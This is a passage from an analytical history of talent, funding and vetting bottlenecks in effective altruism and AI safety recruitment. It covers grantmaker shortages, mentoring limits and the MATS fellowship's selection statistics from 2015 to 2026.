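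Alfrink returned to the subject in 2021, when he thought it had become even more relevant. He had applied to the EA Meta Fund with what he called a wacky project, guessed that it had a 20% chance of being funded, and received a plain rejection, which he said contained about 0.3 bits of information. This is correct, since an outcome with an 80% probability gives −log₂(0.8) ≈ 0.32 bits. He wanted grantmakers to give a small first grant easily, talk to the grantee after each short period, and stop paying when they no longer believed in the project. A funder had once done this with him, and he learned from the decision to stop that it was time to quit.

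### Five diagnoses

Agarwalla's *Collection of constraints in EA* (July 2020) lists Alfrink's post with other accounts of what limited the movement, including Raemon's *Dealing with Network Constraints* and 80,000 Hours' November 2018 article on specific skills. It also includes a 2020 post by Edo Arad, who argued that individual effective altruists were too risk-averse, which could limit what the movement achieved as a whole.

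The table works out what each diagnosis implies. "Applicants" includes people with a project as well as people who want a job.

| What is scarce | More money | More applicants | More grantmakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting (Alfrink) | Stays unspent or goes to established organisations | Longer queue | Funders back more new organisations, which then hire |
| Mentoring and outreach (Melchin) | Little change | Helps only if they arrive with good projects | Helps if they find and coach founders |
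| Senior experts' time (Kulveit) | Little change | More questions for the same experts | Helps a little |
| Networks (Raemon) | Goes to people whom funders already know | More strangers whom nobody can vouch for | Helps if they know different people |
| Willingness to take risks (Arad) | Helps if it protects founders who fail | More competition for safe jobs | Little change unless they back riskier projects |

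In all five cases, adding only money or more of the usual job-seekers helps little. The main disagreement is about adding grantmakers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60 projects a year apply for funding. Grantmakers have time to investigate 20 of them, and specialists have time to advise on 25. Doubling the number of grantmakers would let them investigate 40, but if every project needs a specialist's opinion, the total rises only to 25. Alfrink's diagnosis fits the first five extra projects, because adding grantmakers is enough to get them investigated. Kulveit's fits the rest, because they also require more of the specialists' time.

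The diagnoses also overlap, because the same few people often did several of these jobs. Someone who could judge a proposal on AI could usually also advise its founder and introduce them to others. A reader asked how people could become grantmakers and whether there was room for more. One reply guessed that the limit was management, trust, mentoring and the vetting of grantmakers themselves. Somebody has to judge, train and trust new grantmakers before they can judge projects, and 80,000 Hours and its critics had found the same problem inside single employers in 2018.

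In *The career and the community*, also from March 2019, Richard Ngo suggested a way around this. He guessed that graduates in their first job typically take six months to two years to become a net benefit, partly because supervising them takes time. If they learned to work elsewhere, organisations could later hire them without having to supervise them, and so grow faster. He accepted that a lack of experienced mentors was one obstacle, but thought the movement's social life was another, because it made jobs at its own organisations seem like the only respectable ones. His suggestion relies on outside employers to manage graduates, and takes years to work.

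### Todd's view in late 2020

By November 2020, Benjamin Todd had accepted much of this argument. In an 80,000 Hours interview, he counted grantmaking among the specialist skills the movement lacked. He also said that part of its shortage of organisational capacity was a "searching/vetting bottleneck", meaning difficulty finding out who was interested and who could contribute.

His interviewer, Arden Koehler, observed that when there are too few people to assess projects, less money reaches those projects, which looks from the outside like a shortage of money. A founder who hears nothing for four months may well conclude that the movement has none.

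Todd also explained why a large new donation could make an absorption constraint tighter. Money and some kinds of work are complements, so more of one makes the other more valuable. When funders have more to give, a good grantmaker has more to direct. Entrepreneurs who can run large projects also become more valuable, as do managers, because an organisation can't grow quickly without people to hire and train new staff.

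He thought this imbalance had shrunk somewhat by 2020. He guessed that the number of committed people had grown by about 30% a year, or nearly threefold in four years, while the money had grown less. Funders had also lowered their bar a little since 2015. But they still had no time to assess many small opportunities, and would seriously consider anyone with an excellent plan for spending $10 million.

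Like Beckstead, Todd said the movement had no organization like Teach For America that could take in a thousand people, train them and give them useful work. He saw some progress, since Open Philanthropy had begun to hire and train junior people. He and Koehler thought people who went into government or policy instead would often be on their own, and needed guidance and a community of others doing similar work.

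Todd was unsure what would be scarce next. Money could run short again if the number of people grew faster, and general talent could become scarce if organisations learned to absorb more of it. Coordination was another possibility, because sharing information gets harder as a group grows. He said that nobody needs a job board when there are ten jobs to fill, but that one saves everyone time when there are hundreds.

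### Grantmakers in 2025 and 2026

The best recent evidence comes from AI safety, where funding has grown most. Donors gave about $9 million to this work in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a 2026 career review. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, alone gave over $400 million in 2025.

In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) described his two and a half years on Coefficient's AI governance team. He regularly saw plausibly good enough proposals rejected or delayed too long, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. His account is first-hand evidence for Alfrink's second hypothesis from inside the largest funder. Hazell estimated that the equivalent of only 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide investigated and recommended AI safety grants, though he spent just 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in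 it.

In May 2026 Luke Muehlhauser, who had run Open Philanthropy's 2018 hiring round, made the same case in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. He expected a new grantmaker at Coefficient to move more than $30 million in the first year. If Coefficient hired one fewer, that money would usually sit in an account for another year. Coefficient often hired fewer people than planned, and when a strong candidate turned down an offer, it often had no slightly weaker candidate to hire instead. In 2018 he had described a strong pool of candidates but little ability to assess and use them. By 2026 he was also short of candidates, and had extended the deadline because too few people had applied.

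The blogger Scott Alexander replied that he no longer urged friends to apply when he saw posts like this. Hazell had told him that the real shortage was of relatively senior people, with perhaps six or more years of experience. Alexander wrote that organisations would say they desperately needed people, thousands of very smart people would put effort into applying, and the organisations would turn them all away. The 2019 applicant had made the same complaint. Muehlhauser did not fully agree with Hazell, because his team had hired several people straight from university or graduate school who had moved a lot of money. But he said Coefficient could take only so many of them before it needed more experienced managers. The shortage of grantmakers was therefore partly a shortage of management capacity.

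Alexander had a second objection. He could name five organisations that could each use another $10 million well. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hired people like him for a month or two, and they gave away millions on the basis of fairly simple judgements. If that worked, Coefficient could do the same. Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a good organisation might still lack money:

- it wanted funders other than Coefficient
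- its extra work was useful but below Coefficient's bar
- its needs had grown since Coefficient last looked
- it was waiting in Coefficient's queue

The last two are vetting bottlenecks and the second is a high standard, so both of Alfrink's hypotheses were still plausible seven years later. Muehlhauser added that new staff would mostly work out what was missing, design an organisation to provide it, and look for a founder, which is slower than reading applications. That is close to the outreach Melchin had wanted in 2019.

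All these writers had some reason to stress the shortage. Muehlhauser was advertising jobs, Hazell was moving to another funder, and 80,000 Hours disclosed that Coefficient was its main funder. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, gives a broader view of the field. Manifund is itself a funder and calls many of its figures best guesses. The last column divides the bulletin's figure for expected giving in 2026 by its estimate of staff working on AI safety.

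| Funder | Expected giving, 2026 | Staff | Per member of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $250m | 3 | $83m |
| Coefficient Giving | $1bn | 75 | $13m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200m | 18 | $11m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64m | 10 | $6m |
| Manifund | $8m | 2 | $4m |

A funder with a high figure is not necessarily short of staff, because one large grant takes less work than many small ones. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's row leaves out the twelve part-time advisers who recommended its grants, while Coefficient's staff count includes a share of its support workers. Still, three people can hardly investigate $250 million of grants in much depth, and the OpenAI Foundation was advertising 15 jobs across its programmes.

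Small projects could be short of money even after reviewers had vetted them. In 2026 a new programme called grantmaking.ai received 581 applications and its reviewers endorsed 91, but it spent its entire $1 million on 33 grants. At the average grant of about $30,000, funding all 91 would have cost some $2.8 million, under 0.3% of what Coefficient planned to give that year.

By then, funders had also taken up something like Kulveit's suggestion of letting others hand out small grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave around 40 people budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each to make quick grants. In September 2026 Coefficient passed its career grants programme to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that had made 1,276 grants averaging about $7,200.

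By mid-October 2026, five months after Muehlhauser's appeal, Coefficient's careers page listed no open roles. Coefficient may have filled its posts, or it may have hired as many people as its managers could take on. The page directed would-be founders to Project Tailwind, launched that September, which offers from $200,000 to more than $200 million for new AI safety organisations and lists the ones Coefficient wants to see. Muehlhauser had called founders another bottleneck, but said grantmakers could ease it by spending more time looking for them.

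## How recruitment messages for AI safety changed

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. In 2015, the list of people the field was short of included only researchers, and hardly anyone had the training for the work. Grantmakers and founders are fairly recent additions to that list.

### More money than researchers

In a 2015 essay for 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd described AI safety donors who couldn't find enough people to pay. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge had raised large grants for safety research but might not fill all the posts. Elon Musk had given $10 million through the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies. Open Philanthropy added $1 million, which it estimated would cover the remaining high-quality proposals. Todd also knew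 of other major funders, including billionaires, who wanted to pay safety researchers but thought there were too few good ones.

Open Philanthropy's grant is the best evidence here. Open Philanthropy expected to give away billions, but it stopped at $1 million because it had run out of proposals it liked. The grant doesn't show why there were so few. Perhaps hardly anyone could do the research, or perhaps people who could have done it had nobody to help them turn an interest into a proposal.

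The gap was also small when counted in people. If a researcher costs $100,000 a year (an assumed figure), $11 million pays for 110 years of work, or about 37 people for three years. By Todd's definition, a field can be badly short of researchers and still need only a few dozen.

Todd doubted that higher salaries would help much, because the skills took many years to learn and few people were interested. Some funders worried instead that the research might not get anywhere. They first wanted to see someone make progress, and earlier demonstrations of progress had brought in much more money. Hundreds of students had little reason to retrain on these funders' account, because the funders were waiting for only a handful of excellent researchers.

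### A desperate need with few vacancies

The strongest wording came in June 2017, in the title of Rob Wiblin's podcast episode *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*. Brundage, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, had just written 80,000 Hours' career guide to AI policy.

The conversation was much more cautious than the title. Wiblin said he quite often met very smart people who wanted to work on AI strategy, but that few groups were hiring. Brundage called the jobs at DeepMind and OpenAI, two leading AI developers, "pretty competitive". He told listeners to apply widely and to start in a neighbouring field if they couldn't get exactly the right job. Brundage had no answer when Wiblin asked what kind of person would be most valuable, but he mentioned one vacancy, for a policy researcher at DeepMind.

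The need was mostly in the future. Brundage recalled that about three years earlier people had worried there would be no jobs in technical AI safety. He thought this had put off some graduate students before the jobs started to appear, and he expected something similar in AI policy over the next few years. This is a reasonable argument for training before the vacancies exist, but someone who saw only the title would have expected them to exist already. In *A naive analysis on if EA is Talent constrained*, agent18 complained of finding the desperate need only in the title.

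agent18 also went through 80,000 Hours' March 2017 profile of AI as a problem. It asked for technical researchers, strategy and policy researchers, people in supporting roles, and people to do advocacy and build the field's capacity. agent18 concluded that everything in AI except earning to give was apparently short of people.

### Flynn's warning to talented people

On 27 September 2017, less than four months after the interview, Carrick Flynn told readers of *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* that most of them would have to wait. Flynn had handled much of the recruitment at Brundage's institute for over a year and managed its AI strategy programme. Flynn coined the term "disentanglement research" in the paper, according to EA Forum's *Disentanglement research*. It means turning a young field's vague, tangled questions into questions that other people can study.

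One such question is which paths AI development could plausibly take, and how good policy would differ between them. Without an answer, nobody could say with much confidence whether a government should set up a national AI laboratory or make developers strictly liable for accidents. Laws are hard to reverse and arms races are hard to stop, so Flynn thought most proposals should wait until the overall strategy was clearer. People who would be good at lobbying, drafting laws or running a government programme therefore had little to do yet.

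Disentanglement research could not absorb many of them. Flynn had tried it without success and had seen more capable people struggle too. The ability seemed rare and didn't reliably accompany other talents. The only good sign that someone had it was that they had already done such work well, which made it very hard to hire beginners.

The organisations were also short of capacity. Flynn's institute needed to fill four operations posts within a few months, and similar gaps elsewhere made it harder to build research groups. One of Flynn's reviewers noted that the field needed new institutions to house the research, but that nobody could know which ones to build until the research was further along.

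Flynn estimated that a large majority of those interested in the field, including "extremely talented people", would find it hard to contribute directly in the near term, but gave no figure for how many people it could use during that time. Progress on the basic questions could then create work for dozens or hundreds of others, perhaps at very short notice. Flynn therefore wanted people to study, move into influential jobs and stay in touch, and asked them not to take the lack of a job as a judgement of their worth.

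Flynn was describing an absorption constraint, without using the term, a year before the quarrel over slow hiring. Flynn also combined the optimistic message that the field would need very many people with the pessimistic message that it could use very few of them now. Later writers tended to separate the two.

One reader thought Flynn had underrated the drawbacks of waiting. China had just published a national AI strategy and think tanks in Washington were starting AI programmes, so this reader expected governments to make policy whether or not careful people took part. If that was right, the field already had a use for people who could work in government. Another reader asked why the movement was looking for strategists only among its own members, and suggested inviting outside experts to work in small teams. Each team might include a machine learning expert, a historian and a game theorist,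 and the movement could see whether the teams agreed on anything.

Flynn's essay now carries the label "No longer endorsed".

### Four profiles and their prices

In its November 2018 correction, 80,000 Hours used AI to show what it meant by naming specific skills. It listed four kinds of people:

- machine learning researchers, especially those able to do field-defining work, who understand AI safety
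- operations staff, especially those able to run an academic institute or a nonprofit with fewer than 50 people, who understand the long-term issues
- strategy and policy researchers able to do disentanglement research
- people with the expertise and standing to hold influential government posts, who also know and care about the issue

The third profile uses Flynn's term. Most of the profiles combine an uncommon skill with a commitment to the problem, which makes them narrower than they look. Suppose 5% of machine learning researchers can do field-defining work and 5% understand and care about AI safety (both figures are invented). If the two traits are unrelated, one researcher in 400 fits the profile.

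The list was a big improvement on "talent", though it did not fully address agent18's complaint. It still covered research, operations, strategy and government, so a reader in almost any of these occupations could find a profile to aim for. However, the level of ability required had changed.

80,000 Hours said the shortage arose because large funders, especially Open Philanthropy, had entered its priority areas from about 2014, and demand for certain key posts had risen faster than people could train for them. It said the bottleneck remained four years later.

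That year's leaders survey had tried to estimate the monetary value of such people. Eighteen people answered a question from 80,000 Hours about how much Open Philanthropy should be willing to pay to immediately add someone to the community who could get a particular kind of job.

| Job the person could get | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety research at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $350,000 | $2.5m | $8.2m | $3.29m |
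| Strategy research at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Future of Humanity Institute | $190,000 | $1.43m | $10m | $3.95m |
| AI-related senior security post in the US government | $450,000 | $2.5m | $21.5m | $11.83m |

The medians for two jobs less tied to AI, a biosecurity policy researcher and a China specialist, were about $1 million each.

These sums look higher than the $450,000 for keeping a junior hire for three years, but this question is about someone who would otherwise never have joined the community, so respondents could count the value of a whole career. The answers also depend on what respondents thought Open Philanthropy would otherwise do with the money. Some may have imagined it cutting that year's grants to similar work. Others may have imagined it giving up its last and least valuable grant, perhaps to global health thirty years later, and named a larger sum because they thought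 the money mattered less. 80,000 Hours warned that the results were hard to interpret. For strategy research, the 90th percentile is more than 50 times the 10th, so it seems safe to conclude only that most respondents thought such people were worth a lot.

The words "able to get a job" in the question matter most to someone choosing a career, because a student doesn't know whether they will ever meet that standard. For a student with a 5% chance of becoming a technical researcher of this kind, the median answer implies an expected value of $125,000, before subtracting the cost of training. That value would be lower still if the laboratories had a fixed number of posts, because the new researcher would then displace somebody nearly as good.

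### Comparing the dated texts

In its later material on AI policy, 80,000 Hours warned readers about the risk of doing harm as well as about competition. It wrote on its career page *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation* that the work involved controversial decisions under huge uncertainty and that it was easy to make things worse by accident. It told newcomers to spend their first few years learning how government works, meeting people and doing research before pushing for any particular proposal. The page still mentioned a need for disentanglement research. Brundage's 2017 guide, 80,000 Hours' *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, now has a notice that it is likely to be outdated and a link to a newer guide.

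| Date | Text | People wanted | Warning to readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | Todd's essay | Safety researchers | The skills take many years to learn |
| June 2017 | Brundage interview | AI strategists and policy experts | Jobs are competitive and few groups are hiring |
| September 2017 | Flynn's essay | Disentanglement researchers, some specialists, operations staff | Most people can't contribute directly yet |
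| November 2018 | 80,000 Hours' correction | Four profiles | Any one attempt will probably fail, so have a backup plan |
| Later | 80,000 Hours' AI policy page | People with excellent judgement and caution | It is easy to do harm by accident |

The descriptions become more specific and the warnings more prominent, but the table doesn't suggest that AI recruiters were simply following 80,000 Hours, which corrected itself in November 2018. Flynn's essay, published fourteen months before the correction, is more specific than anything before it and contains the bluntest warning of the five. The essay may even have influenced 80,000 Hours, which took one of its four profiles from Flynn.

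The texts also can't show whether the new wording changed who entered the field. Richard Ngo, for example, got his early optimism mostly from other students. Other things changed at the same time, including the amount of money available and, later, the abilities of AI systems. To measure the wording's effect, someone would have had to ask both entrants and people who gave up what they had read and what they would have done otherwise. The surveys described here didn't include these questions.

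Published advice also lags behind the advice people give in private. In the comments on his February 2021 post *Mentorship, Management, and Mysterious Old Wizards*, Raemon (Raymond Arnold) guessed that advice already being given in conversation generally takes about two years to appear in writing. If so, the dates in the table are late by an unknown amount, and people with good contacts may have heard the warnings well before everyone else.

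### Why mentors are slow to multiply

Raemon's post was about effective altruism in general, but it describes the problem that AI safety programmes later tried to solve. He guessed that the movement's biggest bottleneck was management, meaning someone in an organisation working out what needs doing and who should do it. He thought mentorship, or helping people learn skills and understand the field, was a close second.

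The best mentors Raemon knew were already busy, and any extra hour they spent with a newcomer came out of other valuable work. People with more free time usually knew less. A beginner who has read the well-known posts can tell another beginner what to read, but may also pass on misunderstandings. Raemon saw no unused supply of good mentors, so the way to get more was to train people who would later train others, which takes a long time.

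A simple model with invented numbers shows how long it can take to increase the number of mentors. Suppose a field has 100 mentors, each trains one person a year, and one trainee in five becomes a mentor four years later. The number of mentors stays at 100 for four years, then grows by 20 a year and doubles in the ninth year. The number of applicants can double in a few months if a new AI system makes the news.

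The third shortage Raemon described was of what he called mysterious old wizards, people like Gandalf in *The Hobbit*, who believes in Bilbo before Bilbo believes in himself. Raemon knew a fair number of people in the movement who had become ambitious after someone they respected took them to lunch and told them that their work mattered. This kind of help may take only an hour, but one reader objected that a good wizard has already spent a lot of time getting to know people and problems, so that the challenge suits the person. Raemon had tried to check whether wizards were important and had not found a clear answer.

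### What a training programme asks of its mentors

The largest AI safety fellowship, MATS, spreads mentoring across many researchers who work elsewhere. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, its summer programme would place 120 fellows with 100 mentors or their research groups, including teams at the AI company Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute. The main phase lasts 10 to 12 weeks. Fellows can expect at least an hour a week with a mentor, plus written messages. MATS's own research managers also meet most fellows weekly to help with planning and obstacles. Fellows who do well can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and about 80% of applicants in recent cohorts got one.

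Mentors in this arrangement can commit fairly little time. At the minimum of an hour a week, a fellow needs 12 hours of meetings with a mentor over 12 weeks. If a new employee needs four hours of supervision a week for a year (an assumed figure), that is about 200 hours, enough for 16 fellows at the minimum. Some mentors give much more time, but the difference helps to explain how training could grow faster than employment, since a senior researcher who has no time to supervise another junior colleague may still have an hour a week for a fellow.

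MATS has grown quickly. It had 446 fellows in four years, according to one of its adverts, and it added a third yearly cohort in 2026. Ryan Kidd, its co-director, described it as well funded by Coefficient Giving, so most applicants were not kept out by a lack of money.

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) gives unusually complete figures for the summer cohort.

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
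|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Applied to particular mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Invited to a test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor's group | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The last two rows differ by 63 people, whom mentors ranked and who went onto a waiting list. On these figures, MATS could have made 50% more offers to people its mentors had approved. The number of people mentors would have approved may be higher, because a mentor with two places has little reason to rank a twentieth candidate.

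Nine years after the claim of a "desperate need" for AI strategists, strategy was still one of the harder ways into the field. MATS made offers to about 3.8% of applicants who chose policy and strategy, compared with 6.4% of those who chose empirical research. Applicants could choose several tracks, so the groups overlap.

### How well can anyone pick the right people?

A programme this selective does little harm if it reliably finds the best applicants. MATS (2026) checked this by comparing earlier fellows' applications with the ratings their mentors later gave them. In three cohorts, the information in the applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. Applicants with high scores on a timed coding test were much more likely to get in, but among those admitted the score had almost no relation to the mentor's rating.

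These results understate how useful the applications are, because mentors rated only the people who got in. A measure can screen out the weakest applicants even if it can't rank the strong ones. Still, most applicants near the cutoff were strong, so chance must have decided many of their results. MATS's analysis recommends dropping the coding test or giving it less weight.

Selection also takes applicants a lot of time. MATS (2026) said in its autumn 2026 advert that applying takes only one to two hours. That can be true of the first form but still mislead applicants who get further. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025), who applied for an earlier cohort and did not get an offer, logged 22 hours: 4 on the general application, 13 on applications to particular mentors, 2 on the coding test and 3 on a work test.

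If the summer applicants took as long at each stage as yeedrag did, they spent about 22,000 hours in total, or about 170 hours per offer. This is a rough estimate because the process changed between the two cohorts.

Other programmes now publish their acceptance rates and encourage people to apply anyway. SPAR, another research programme, reported that in autumn 2025 it accepted 13% of people who applied to one or two projects, 20% of those who applied to three to five, and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. It advised people to apply to many projects, which is good advice for each applicant but doesn't create more places. One fellowship said in its invitation that it accepted about 3% of applicants and that interested people should probably apply. In 2017, by contrast, a listener learned that the jobs were competitive only late in an interview.

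### More trainees than the field has workers

In spring 2026, Weronika Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* gathered what people had published about hiring in the field over the previous three years. It reported that many research fellowships accepted fewer than 3% of applicants but would still produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows that year.

By one rough count, about 1,100 people worked full-time in AI safety in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. If that is right, one year's fellows would outnumber the existing workforce roughly two to one. Kidd said that 80% of MATS alumni from before 2025 work on AI safety. If every programme matched that rate, 1,600 to 2,000 people would join the field in one year.

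That is hard to believe, and there are several possible explanations. The 2025 count may be too low, since others in the field speak of a few thousand researchers. Some people may complete two or three programmes, because the shorter ones serve as preparation for MATS. MATS may also place its fellows much better than other programmes do. Zurek suspected this last explanation, and thought the overall share was unlikely to be much above 80% and could well be lower.

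In an alumni survey by MATS, at least 83% of respondents from each cohort reported a link to an AI safety organisation, but MATS warned that the sample strongly favours engaged alumni because answering was voluntary. Asked what MATS had done for them, 32 people mentioned better skills and 30 a stronger résumé. So the fellowship's name seems to have helped people get jobs about as often as what they learned there. Such a credential is useful in a field that struggles to judge strangers, but it doesn't increase the number of jobs.

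Late in 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Teichman reported on the EA Forum that the main problem is a lack of senior researchers to supervise the many talented juniors entering the field. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, even when there is money for more. Organisations therefore hire people who need very little supervision. They also can't risk a bad hire, so they rely heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues who have worked with the candidate.

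GiveWell described the same mechanism in 2013, but Teichman found exceptions. Some larger organisations had people free to supervise but could not hire because of internal headcount limits. A three-month fellowship was also often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who works well only under close supervision. Some employers suggested four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but would produce less research.

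Teichman's report and MATS's adverts give different impressions of the same field. A few months after the report came out, MATS was still calling reducing AI risk one of the world's most "talent-constrained" challenges. Both descriptions are accurate if "talent" means experienced researchers, but MATS addressed the advert to people from a wide range of backgrounds and career stages. 80,000 Hours had tried to remove this ambiguity in 2018.

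### Which shortages lasted

The four profiles of 2018 can be compared with what Teichman and Zurek reported in 2026.

| Profile in 2018 | Reports in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Machine learning researchers who can define the field | Many juniors, but few people who can set a research agenda or supervise |
| Operations staff who can run small organisations | Still scarce, especially at senior level |
| Strategy researchers who can clarify basic questions | Little recent public information |
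| Policy experts who understand AI safety | Still scarce, especially people who combine technical and policy knowledge |

The only large change is in the first row, where most of the training programmes are. The fellowships seem to have produced plenty of people who can carry out research, but they haven't yet produced many who can lead it, as we would expect from a slow supply of mentors.

AI itself may reduce the demand for junior staff. Teichman's interviewees found that experienced engineers got much more out of AI tools than beginners, who often accepted poor code without noticing. Organisations expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years, and more people with the judgement to decide what is worth studying. Someone who trained in 2026 to run experiments on an existing agenda could find, like the web developers of 2016, that demand had shifted to other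 skills. When a reader asked how well the predictions in MATS's previous report, from 2024, had held up, the reply was that MATS had not formally checked them but that they had seemed broadly right.

The clearest public call for more people in 2026 was for competent generalists, such as programme managers, recruiters, chiefs of staff and founders. In April Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that help people enter AI safety, argued that the field lacked them and wrote, "Our bottleneck isn't funding or ideas, it's people." A research vacancy often drew dozens of qualified applicants, whereas a generalist vacancy might draw hundreds of applicants, of whom at most five met the basic requirements. They counted about 20 research fellowships and only about seven for everyone else, with around 300 places.

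They thought the field was getting less from each additional researcher, especially those outside the top 10%. Readers had responded similarly to Chris Clay's *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* in 2025, asking for more support for founders without a technical background and for people who could work with the media.

When hundreds of people apply and no one is hired, generalists may be scarce, or the requirements may be too strict. Kairos and Constellation asked for general competence, strong commitment to the mission and a good understanding of AI safety. They argued that a programme manager without that understanding would miss valuable opportunities. Requiring it rules out nearly everyone who has done the job in another field. Their post gives no example of an organisation that dropped this requirement and regretted it.

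Zurek had written that almost no pools of experienced field-builders existed outside the AI safety community. Commenters found this astounding. One pointed to the environmental movement, where the Sierra Club has been organising people for over 130 years. The same commenter also cited labour, religious and voter registration movements, which have thousands of experienced organisers, and suspected that AI safety organisations were looking in the wrong places or were content with the people they had. Zurek replied that such people exist but are hard to find, because they don't gather anywhere an employer could advertise.

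Pay may also be part of the answer. Zurek observed that technical jobs in AI safety usually pay better than field-building jobs, and that leading an organisation often brings no more reward than doing research. Organisers of university groups, who seem well suited to this work, mostly planned to become researchers. Vipul Naik's question about pay applies here at least as well as it did in 2014.

Evidence for the other supposed shortages is thin. Zurek found no solid data on whether the field had too few founders and very little on hiring in policy organisations. Much of the public information came from a few sources, chiefly MATS and Coefficient Giving. Some fellowships accepted fewer people than they had room for, despite rejecting almost everyone who applied. Their intake that year was limited by the standard they set or by their ability to recognise who met it.

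Kairos and Constellation had announced their own remedy in the same post, a three-month residency for 15 to 30 generalists. Each resident would start a project, such as a conference or a recruiting service, and learn by running it. The first residency ended on 28 August 2026, and the organisers hoped to place most of the job-seeking residents within a year of that date.
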